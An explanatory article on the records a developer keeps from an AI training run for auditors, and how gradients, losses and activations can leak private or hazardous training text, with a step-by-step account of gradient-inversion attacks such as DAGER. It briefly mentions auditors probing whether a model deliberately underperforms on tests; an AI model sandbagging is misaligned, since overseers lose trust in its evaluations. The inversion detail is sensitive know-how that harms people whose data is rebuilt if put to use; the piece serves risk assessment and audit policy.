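# Training records kept for AI oversight and the data they can leak

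## What a training run records and how a record can leak

Training records, or telemetry, are the data that a developer saves about the training of an AI model, apart from the finished model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, by showing it text and correcting its predictions, often more than a million times. Each round of correction produces intermediate numbers, most of which the computers overwrite within seconds. Safety auditors, who check how a model was made and whether it acquired dangerous knowledge during training, have reasons to want some of these numbers kept. But the numbers are computed from the training text, and an outsider could use some of them to work out what the model was trained on, including private or dangerous text. A curve of the average error over a whole run reveals almost nothing about the text, but the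 correction computed from a single document can reveal that document.

### One training step

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where tokens are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector a layer computes for a token is called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how poor the prediction was and equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and about 6.9 when the probability is one in a thousand. The loss of a sequence is the average over all its tokens.

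The software then works backwards from the loss through the layers and computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The resulting list, one number per weight, is the gradient. A training step handles many sequences together, a batch, usually spread over many machines. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, write the rest of the step in two lines, for *N* machines with gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₙ and current weights *W*:

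*g* = (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

new *W* = *W* − η*g*

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move. Most current runs replace *g* with running averages of recent gradients, but the text still affects the weights through those gradients.

Each stage can leave a record. The developer can save the activations at any chosen layers, and the loss for each token and for the whole sequence. Repeated measurements of the loss on the same sequence during training form a loss trace. A per-example gradient is the gradient for one sequence before averaging, and the batch gradient is the average over the batch. Ordinary software sums per-example gradients as it goes and never saves them individually, so keeping them takes extra work. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.

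This example uses a model with 7 billion weights and a hidden size of 4,096, so each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model trains on batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. This setup is close to that of the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an open model that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. That model has the same hidden size and number of sequences per batch, but its sequences are eight times as long. Two bytes per number is a fair assumption for activations and gradients, since Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, used a 16-bit format for both when they trained a model of this size. The resulting sizes are as follows.

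| Record | One sequence | A run of one trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | about 4 KB | about 4 TB |
| One loss value | 4 bytes | 3.9 GB |
| A loss for every token | 4 KB | 4 TB |
| Activations of one layer | 8.4 MB | 8,200 TB |
| Full per-example gradient | 14 GB | about 14 million TB |

Averaging leaves one gradient per step, which reduces the figure in the last row by a factor of 512, but it is still about 27,000 TB.

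A record's size limits how much it can reveal. A four-byte loss value can distinguish about 4 billion cases, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly 10 to the power 4,613 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so no method can recover an arbitrary text from a single loss value. Size does not rule out recovery from large records such as a per-example gradient, which takes up more than 3 million times as much space as the text behind it. Only experiments can show whether anyone can recover the text from one. The finished model's 14 GB of weights can hold at most a small part of the 4 TB of training text word for word.

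Developers also decide what to keep based on its size. Liu and colleagues published their model, Amber, with its training data, 360 checkpoints, and logs of the loss and of the load on the processors. For the gradient, those logs record only the norm, a single number that measures its length. A larger model from the same project came with 140 checkpoints, system logs and the exact order of the training data, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Storing full gradients for every sequence would take far more space, so an auditor who wants something like them will have to use a sample, an average or a compressed form.

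### Membership, reconstruction and extraction

Discussions of leaked training data often conflate several harms, including membership inference and reconstruction. Membership inference means deciding whether an item the attacker already holds was in the training data. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) call the answer "single-bit information" in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*. Reconstruction means using a record to recover the content of training data that the attacker doesn't already have. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image models, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem, and the search is much harder.

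A precise enough membership test becomes a reconstruction method when the list of candidates is short enough to try them all. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved a version of this. For *n* training examples and a tolerated failure rate δ, their attacker tests *n*²/δ candidates and keeps those that pass. The probability that the test wrongly accepts a non-member must be on the order of δ²/*n*². With 1,000 examples and δ at 1%, that means 100 million candidates and about one false alarm in 10 billion tests, which is extremely demanding. Their attacker also designs the distribution that the data come from, which a thief with somebody else's archive cannot do. Free text has too many possible sequences to search, but a seven-digit phone number is quite feasible to find if the attacker can guess the other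 words in the sentence, because there are only 10 million numbers to try.

An attacker who can accurately reconstruct a training example can also infer membership. Suppose the attacker must say which of two candidates the developer trained on. If the reconstruction's error is less than half the distance between the two, the candidate closer to the reconstruction is the right one. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) uses this argument to show that protection against a membership attacker who knows the rest of the training set also protects against accurate reconstruction. However, a safeguard too weak to hide membership may still prevent an attacker from reconstructing the content.

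An attacker can extract memorized training text from a finished model by prompting it, without any training record. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a model given 50 tokens from a book will produce the next 50 exactly, and counts anything above one in a thousand as a success. Across 14 models and 200 books, most models had not memorized most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could generate nearly all of the book from its first few words.

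The finished model also leaks membership, though usually not much. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion weights to measure how well the strongest attacks work. Their attack compares the target model's loss on an item with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained on the item and some not. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is random guessing. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. They also found no correlation between how well membership inference and extraction succeed, so a developer who tests for one learns little about the other. Results like these provide a baseline for judging records. If anyone with access to the model can already extract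 a passage, a stored gradient of that passage adds little for them.

Researchers who measure text reconstruction mostly report ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores first used to grade machine-written summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the original and the reconstruction share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. Suppose the original is "the patient tested positive in May" and the attack returns "in May the patient tested negative". Five of six words match, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.83. Three of five word pairs match (0.6), and the longest common sequence is "the patient tested", three words of six (0.5). The ROUGE-1 score is high even though the reconstruction reverses the test result. An attacker cannot compute any of these scores without the original, so a high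 ROUGE score in an experiment does not mean that a real attacker would know which parts to believe.

### Who holds the record, and what else they need

The attacker could be a thief who copies an archive and can work on it for years or, less obviously, an auditor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proposes using cryptographic proofs to check claims about a model, assumes a "semi-honest" auditor, who follows the procedure and reports the result truthfully but may try to recover the weights, the activations or the private training text from whatever they receive. That seems the right assumption for most oversight, where the auditor has a contract and a reputation to lose but is still curious.

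Cooper and colleagues count dozens of copyright suits over the training of language models, and a court might order a developer to hand over its training records in one of them. An author who sues over a book already owns the text and wants to prove that the developer used it, so membership inference would give the author evidence. A patient whose letter is in the same archive would consider the same kind of inference a breach of privacy. An employee who joins years later might also find old records on a shared drive, perhaps after the company has deleted the training text itself.

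The record alone is seldom enough for any of these people to recover the data. Zhu and colleagues showed how an attacker can rebuild data by gradient inversion. The attacker starts from a random guess, computes the gradient that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the stolen one. Computing that gradient requires the model's code and its weights from the same training step. Zhu and colleagues had in mind several hospitals training one model together without pooling their patients' files, where every participant has both the code and the weights. In an archive, the weights are a separate file, which the developer can store elsewhere or not at all. Activations also mean little without the layers that produced them.

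The checkpoint from the same step is therefore the most valuable record to have alongside a gradient, but often it will not exist. Amber, for example, has 360 checkpoints, or about one for every 760 steps. If the developer has also kept every batch gradient, however, someone can rebuild later missing checkpoints without any of the training text. They need one checkpoint, the saved state of the optimizer (the software that applies the updates) and the training settings. They can then apply the stored gradients in order to get the weights for any later step, up to rounding.

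Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that earlier attacks on text assumed that the attacker knew the exact length of every sequence and that the developer had switched off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of the network at each step. Their own attack needs neither assumption, so it would be unwise to count on such details for protection. Keeping the defence secret is also unreliable, since Li and colleagues tested five ways of disguising gradients and found that most stopped only attackers who did not know which one was in use.

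### Added exposure

A training record leaks data only if it reveals that data to someone who does not already have it. The developer has the training data, so a record that would let its own engineers rebuild a document is not a leak for that reason alone. Olmo 3's records can leak almost nothing, whichever ones are saved, because Ettinger and colleagues released the training text along with the checkpoints and logs. If a developer trained a model on hospital letters bought under a confidentiality agreement, the same kinds of files could be as sensitive as the letters.

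The risk grows when a developer keeps records longer than the data they came from. The developer may delete a document because a licence has expired or a person has asked for its removal, and a gradient in a backup can then be the last copy, though few people would recognise it as one. The risk also grows when the developer shares records more widely than the data, for instance with an auditor who has no permission to read the text, or protects them less carefully, which is easy to do with files that look like engineering logs. A company that restricts access to its training text but leaves per-token losses on an internal dashboard is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the losses reveal nothing about the text.

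How much a leak matters also depends on what the text is. With personal data, revealing membership, the fact that a text was in the training data, can do harm by itself. If a model was trained only on letters from an HIV clinic, knowing that a certain letter was among them amounts to knowing the diagnosis. Wen and colleagues call the disclosure of membership a severe privacy breach for this reason. Membership reveals little about anyone when the text is a public web page and the training data is a crawl of the whole web. When the content itself could leak, exactness matters, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

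Hazardous data is text that could help someone cause serious harm, such as detailed weapons knowledge. Models do memorize such text, and *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) lists harmful text with copyrighted text among the things they are known to reproduce. The danger lies in reconstruction, because a person who wants a recipe for a toxin gains almost nothing from a membership test, which requires already having the recipe. Even a rebuilt text with a poor ROUGE score may contain all the important information, since someone with training in chemistry can reorder garbled steps and find a missing solvent in a textbook. Unlike a leaked diagnosis, which harms the person it describes, a leaked weapon design threatens people who never appeared in the data and had no say in what the developer kept.

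## What auditors and laws ask developers to keep

Auditors and regulators mostly want documents and test results from AI developers. Some audit proposals also list activations, gradients and old checkpoints as things an auditor might examine. But neither the leading audit proposal nor the current laws call for developers to save activations and gradients while a model trains.

### Four levels of audit

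*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for what outsiders should see. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best, and an audit as an independent check of a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information. The plan has four assurance levels, each adding to the access given at the level below. The table shows the parts that concern training, with the paper's cost estimates, which are very uncertain.

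| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees of training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements about training; several checkpoints or variants, which the auditor can query but not open | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; parts of the training data | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models' weights; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; the training data | Several million dollars a year |
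| 4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal any tampering, across all the developer's machines | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At level 1, the auditor largely takes the developer's word. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, but would still miss a training run that nobody disclosed. At level 3, the auditor could find a large hidden run by comparing the logs with the company's computing power. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company will cheat if it can, as when rival states check each other's promises. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

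They don't specify what a training log contains. Judging by its purpose, it would mostly describe the run as a whole, including when it took place, how many machines it used and what its settings were. Liu and colleagues published logs of this kind for Amber. The request for training data is far more intrusive. A level 3 auditor can already read the data, so a record that leaks it matters more if it reaches a level 2 auditor, who sees only part of the data, or a thief.

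The plan lists activations and gradients under model internals, in an appendix on types of access. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on any prompt and read its activations, for instance to investigate whether the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. This requires no file from the training run. Similarly, anyone with a checkpoint and a text can recompute the gradient for that text, at least approximately. Saving gradients during training therefore helps an auditor mainly when the checkpoint or the text will be missing later.

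The appendix includes "checkpoint histories", which let an auditor see how a model's abilities and behaviour changed during training. If the developer has deleted the old checkpoints, the auditor can recover them only by repeating the training or replaying a complete set of saved gradients. The developer therefore needs to plan ahead for questions an auditor may ask later, such as when a model learned to design a toxin.

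### What developers fear, and the answers to it

Developers have several reasons to refuse deep access. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it could lead to leaks, theft and sabotage of trade secrets or of assets that matter to national security. Privacy law limits who may see some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several competitors could also carry knowledge from one to another.

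Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe the resulting stalemate, in which developers restrict access because of security worries and evaluators then lack the information they need. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. It sorts the dangers into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and persistent access. None specifically covers rebuilding training text from other records. The report's risk matrix treats training data as a separate type of access, but a developer who used the report to judge an archive of gradients could easily file it under model internals and overlook the people whose letters could be rebuilt from it.

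Most of the answers to these objections come from other industries. Companies considering a merger already let outsiders examine secret files in "clean rooms", isolated environments from which information cannot easily leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with auditors working on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, under confidentiality agreements with real penalties. Developers can also divide an audit so that no single auditor sees everything. A more technical option is the secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs computations without exposing the data inside it. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in production. If a developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions,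 as financial auditors do.

These answers are fairly convincing on what an auditor might copy or repeat, but they do much less to address theft from the developer. A clean room controls what leaves with the auditor, while the archive stays on the company's servers for as long as the company keeps it. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that a developer may protect its public product well and leave its "experiment tracking" and internal repositories comparatively exposed, and training records are likely to be kept there. They add that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. The security objection is therefore stronger against creating a new archive for auditors than against showing them existing records under supervision.

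### Retention and audit laws

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Developers can meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the Code must complete a documentation form for each model and keep it for at least ten years after release. The form covers the training method and the reasons for choosing it, the source, type and amount of data, how the developer selected that data, and the energy and computing power used in training.

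The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must keep detailed records of safety and risk management for ten years and reports of serious incidents for at least five. These documents describe training and testing, so a developer could keep all of them and still delete the gradients, activations and individual losses as soon as training ended. The Act also requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but those logs record events while the system is in use.

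According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can also request information about a model and access to it. Such a request might cover raw records that a developer has kept, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep fewer.

The American state laws also focus on documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers may black out trade secrets in what they publish, but must then keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

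Illinois's SB 315 goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will need evidence to work from, so the law could create demand for training records even though it doesn't name any.

The same could happen under the voluntary commitments that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made to the White House. They agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, and it is hard to know what the auditors will examine until those standards appear.

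None of these duties, as the sources describe them, requires a developer to save gradients, activations or the loss on each training example. Developers who keep such records do so for their own reasons or because an auditor has asked for them.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) pushes developers towards keeping less. They may hold only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR sets no fixed time limit. It allows longer storage, with safeguards, for scientific research and for archiving in the public interest, but a company's private audit file would not obviously qualify.

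These rules apply to a training record only if it counts as personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered the closely related question of when a finished model is anonymous. It concluded that a model trained on personal data cannot be assumed to be anonymous. The developer must show that there is an insignificant likelihood of anyone extracting personal data about people in the training set, or obtaining it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. The attacks that the Board mentions for testing include membership inference and reconstruction.

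The opinion is about models rather than training records, but the underlying test is still whether someone can identify a person, so regulators would probably reason similarly. An average loss curve for a whole run would easily count as anonymous. The gradient of a single hospital letter, stored beside the matching checkpoint, probably would not, because Zhu and colleagues showed that gradient inversion can recover training data. Moving the checkpoint to another server in the same company may not change the answer, because the test also covers the developer's own means of identifying people.

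If a record is personal data, the developer needs a legal ground for keeping it. A legal obligation can be that ground only if it comes from the law of the EU or a member state, and no such law among those above requires raw training records. An American audit law would not qualify. The developer would most likely have to argue that its interest in a safety audit outweighs the interests of the people in the data, and that a less revealing record would not be enough for the audit. For health data, the GDPR also requires a justification from a separate list. If a patient has the right to make the developer delete a letter, the same right would extend to an archived gradient that still identifies the patient.

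Under the GDPR, the chance that an auditor might want the records is a poor argument for keeping everything. It is much easier to defend keeping particular checkpoints that an auditor has requested for a stated test and until a stated date.

### The dispute over usage logs

A 2026 dispute over usage logs shows how customers react when a developer keeps their text for safety reasons. These logs contain the prompts people send to a finished model and the answers they get back. They are not training records, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not train on business customers' data.

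Many businesses had agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after it handles a request. Starting June 9, 2026, Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models, the Mythos class. According to Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days for safety purposes, on every platform that offers them. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant whose company works closely with Anthropic, who described "an almost allergic reaction" among firms. In August, OpenAI reiterated its offer of zero retention and previewed a system in which customers could store the data themselves.

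Anthropic announced a similar solution on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the company wants to monitor use because some attackers use stolen customer accounts, and they are hard to notice without watching for unusual traffic. Under the new arrangement, the data goes into cloud storage that the customer controls, and eligible customers get zero retention on two of the models until the system is ready. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by late November business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

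The compromise treats whether a record exists and who holds it as separate questions. It works for usage logs because the customer owns the text, has a strong reason to guard it and can switch to another provider. Training data seldom has a single owner like that. A hospital that licensed its letters to a developer could perhaps hold the records derived from them, but nobody could do the same for the millions of people whose words are in a web crawl. Training records may also need to be kept for much longer. Businesses objected to 30 days of retention, but an auditor investigating how a model acquired an ability might want a checkpoint several years old.

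### What thieves took from AI providers

There is little evidence on how well AI companies protect stored text. A study by the security firm Dragos provides some of the most concrete. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos planted secrets in two million prompts and discovered three breaches at AI providers. Dragos sent the prompts between July and November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each prompt contained its own links and working login keys. The keys opened only empty Amazon cloud accounts that Dragos was watching, so any attempt to use one proved that somebody had read that prompt. None of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them.

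In the largest theft, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived rather than stealing an archive. Deleting stored prompts sooner would not have stopped them. At the other two providers, some of the stolen prompts were marked for zero retention. The providers may have stored them anyway, or the attackers may again have copied them in transit.

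Dragos got the clearest evidence of a stored copy without a break-in, by planting links in prompts it sent to a Chinese AI lab's models. It found that the lab, which it did not name, had opened the links from more than half the prompts. One link turned up in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people opened it within two minutes from six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. KBY Technologies explains that Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have taken the rest from a saved copy.

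OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers, responded by dropping three of those providers. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the access points for particular models), some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The developer MiniMax then admitted that its security monitoring had copied links from some requests into security logs, even when OpenRouter had marked the requests for zero retention. MiniMax has since deleted the links, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary from the site anoni.net. This is probably the closest parallel to training records, because a company collecting data for security stored private content it had promised not to keep, in a file that looked like routine engineering output.

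Dragos could detect the thefts because the attackers tried the stolen keys, in some cases within hours. A thief who copied an archive of gradients would have to rebuild the text from them before having a key to try, so planted secrets might not alert the developer for years.

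## Gradients of single examples

Text is easiest to reconstruct from a gradient when the gradient comes from a single training example. Each layer's gradient is a mixture of the vectors that went into that layer. In the first layer those vectors represent words, so an attacker who can separate the mixture can read the text.

### How a layer's inputs get into its gradient

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers, the input *x*, and computes each output as a weighted sum of them. The backward pass computes the back-propagated errors, *e*, which measure how much the loss would change if each output rose slightly.

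If the weight connecting input number *i* to output number *j* increases by a tiny amount, output *j* changes by *x*ᵢ times that amount, and the layer's other outputs stay the same. The loss changes by *e*ⱼ times the change in output *j*. The gradient for this weight is therefore *x*ᵢ*e*ⱼ, one input number times one error. The table shows these gradients for the input (2, −1, 3) and the errors (0.5, −0.2).

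| | Output 1 (error 0.5) | Output 2 (error −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Input −1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Input 3 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

Both columns are multiples of the input, so someone who has only these six gradient values can tell that the input was proportional to (2, −1, 3) without knowing the weights, the errors or the loss. If the layer also adds a constant, called a bias, to each output, the gradient of the bias is the error, and dividing the first column by its error, 0.5, gives the input exactly. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) mentions the simplest case, a model that is a single weighted sum, where the gradient is the input.

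A text sends many tokens through the layer, each with its own input and errors, and the software adds up the resulting tables. If the rows of a matrix *X* hold the inputs and the rows of *E* hold the errors, the gradient is

*G* = *X*ᵀ*E*

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Suppose a second token has the input (0, 1, 1) and the errors (0.3, 0.4). The columns of the summed gradient are then (1, −0.2, 1.8) and (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2), and neither input is visible in them. But each column is a mixture of the two inputs, so it lies in the plane that contains both. An attacker can work out that plane from the columns alone. Here, doubling a vector's first number, adding the second and subtracting the third gives zero for every vector in the plane. Both true inputs pass this test, while a wrong guess such as (1, 1, 1) gives 2 and fails.

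The span of some vectors is the set of all their mixtures, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. Two tokens give a gradient of rank two at most. In a layer with more outputs, a third token could make the span fill all three dimensions, and then every guess would pass the test. So the attack works only if there are fewer tokens than numbers in each input.

*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) notes that an attacker can usually read the number of inputs from the rank alone. For a single text, that number is roughly its length in tokens. The paper also shows that if the layer has a bias, dividing by the bias gradient produces mixtures whose proportions add up to one, which removes one more dimension from the space where the inputs could be.

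### Attacks that adjust a guess

Researchers knew before 2019 that some gradients leak words. A model looks up each token's first vector, its embedding, in a table, and a training step produces non-zero gradients only for the rows it used. Those rows therefore show which words the text contains. Zhu and colleagues called this leakage "shallow" because the words have no order and many sentences could fit them.

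Gradient inversion aims to recover whole sentences. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attack adjusts the embeddings of a guessed sentence to bring its gradient closer to the real one, then replaces each embedding with the closest one in the model's embedding table. The test used BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and three sentences from the website of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. After 30 rounds, one string of random word fragments had turned into the conference's call for submissions, correct except for the capital letters. The model's weights were random, so the attack works from the first step of training.

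The approach works poorly on longer texts and larger models. In *FedSpy-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) attribute this to the way the gradient blends all the tokens together and to the many false solutions on which the attacker's search can get stuck. Later attacks improved on it. LAMP, for example, uses a language model to favour plausible sentences, but it still scored only 31.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 for single sentences from film reviews with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It scored 10.1 on a 512-token legal text.

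### How DAGER works

Those two scores come from *DAGER* (2024), which introduced an attack of the same name that recovers many texts exactly. Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, which made the earlier attacks harder but helps this one. The attacker can test whether each token's embedding fits the gradient instead of searching through all possible vectors.

The attack uses the query matrices, which are linear layers at the start of each attention layer. An attention layer lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. If the model's hidden size is *d*, the gradient of a query matrix normally has *d* rows, and its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. *DAGER* proves that if there are fewer than *d* tokens and their errors are linearly independent, the gradient's columns have the same span as the layer's inputs. It also proves that a random vector has zero probability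 of lying in that span.

The attacker first finds the span with a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that produces a set of perpendicular directions and shows which of them matter. They then compute the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and measure its distance from the span. Because computers round numbers, the distance is never quite zero even for the right tokens, so the attacker accepts any token with a distance below 0.00001.

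In GPT-2, the embeddings include each token's position, so the attacker can test each token at each position and learn which tokens the text contains and where they might appear. Llama models add position information later, inside the attention layer, so for them this step produces only an unordered list of tokens.

The attacker recovers the tokens' order from the second attention layer. The vector for each token entering that layer depends only on that token and the ones before it, because models that predict the next token are built not to use later tokens. So the attacker tries each token on the list as the opening token, runs it through the first block of the model and checks whether the result lies in the span of the second query gradient. They keep the candidates that pass, add each possible second token, check again, and continue until no extension passes.

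This makes the search much smaller. A sequence of 1,024 tokens contains at most 1,024 different tokens, so trying all of them at every position takes about a million checks, rather than one check for every possible sequence. One of *DAGER*'s tests used 32 sequences with 391 tokens in total. The first layer cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second layer narrowed them to the correct 32.

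Besides the gradients of the two query matrices, the attacker needs the embedding table and the first block of the model. They do not need the later layers, the length of the text or a language model to judge whether a guess is plausible. The one token they cannot recover is the last, because the model only has to predict it and never processes it as an input.

It isn't clear how closely the checkpoint has to match the gradient. In one experiment, GPT-2 trained on 16 film reviews for 10 rounds, in groups of four, and the attacker saw only the total change in the weights. The attack scored 95.4 even though the weights changed at each of the 40 updates. The score fell to 84.2 when the learning rate was five times as high. An attacker could probably use a slightly outdated checkpoint, then, but 40 small updates are far fewer than the 760 steps between Amber's checkpoints.

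### What the tests recovered

*DAGER* tested the attack on three collections of short texts. CoLA has sentences for judging grammar, about 4 to 9 words long, SST-2 has film-review phrases of 4 to 13 words, and Rotten Tomatoes has review sentences of 10 to 27 words. With one text at a time, the attack recovered every word from both GPT-2 and BERT. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for larger batches, each averaged over 100 batches. The hidden size is 768 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

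| Model and texts | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Llama 2, CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Llama 2, SST-2 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Llama 2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The attack fails where the rank condition predicts it will. Sixty-four sentences averaging 12 tokens already reach GPT-2's limit of 768 tokens, and most Rotten Tomatoes sentences are longer than 12 tokens. On Llama 2, even 128 reviews stay below the limit of 4,096 tokens, and the attack recovers nearly all of the text. Larger models usually have larger hidden sizes, so they leak more text to this attack.

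BERT was harder to attack with several texts at once. It processes each token using the tokens both before and after it, so the attacker has to test whole sentences instead of adding one token at a time. With eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the score fell to 37.1. This difficulty gives little protection to today's chatbots, which are nearly all built on models that process each token using only earlier ones.

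Most of these experiments trained the model to classify a text, for example as positive or negative, which *DAGER* treats as the harder case for an attacker. When GPT-2 was trained on next-token prediction instead, the scores on smaller batches were still above 99. The attack also takes little compute. Running it on a hundred single reviews with Llama 2 took 7.6 hours on one data-centre GPU, or less than five minutes each.

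Researchers have tested the attack much less on long texts. *DAGER* reports one experiment with documents from the European Court of Human Rights, cut to 512 tokens, in which the attack recovered the text perfectly from GPT-2's gradients. That length is two-thirds of GPT-2's hidden size. A sequence of 1,024 tokens is only a quarter of a hidden size of 4,096, so it should be further from the point where the test fails, although finding the right order would take a longer search.

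### Fine-tuning and rounded numbers

Developers often adapt a finished model with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a form of further training that takes little compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to some of those weights. If *A* has *r* columns, so does its gradient, and the gradient's rank cannot exceed *r*. DAGER therefore requires the number of tokens to be below *r* rather than below the hidden size.

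*DAGER* tested this on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model with *r* = 256 and scored 94.8. But 256 is unusually high for *r*, which typically ranges from 1 to 64 according to *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026). At those values, the gradient of even a single paragraph would often be too full for the test.

Sami and colleagues get around the limit by tampering with the model before training, so that each column of the LoRA gradient mainly carries one token. Someone who supplied the original model could do this, but a thief who copies an archive after the run could not. Meerza and colleagues designed an attack for LoRA-style training that leaves the model unchanged and uses the span to guide a search instead of as a strict pass-or-fail test. A small *r* makes an archive of LoRA gradients harder to attack but does not guarantee that the training data is safe.

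Rounding also weakens the attack, which matters for an archive that stores gradients at two bytes per number. In exact arithmetic, the gradient of a 16-token text has rank at most 16. If the developer rounds each entry to save space, the errors point in every direction and push the true tokens slightly out of the span.

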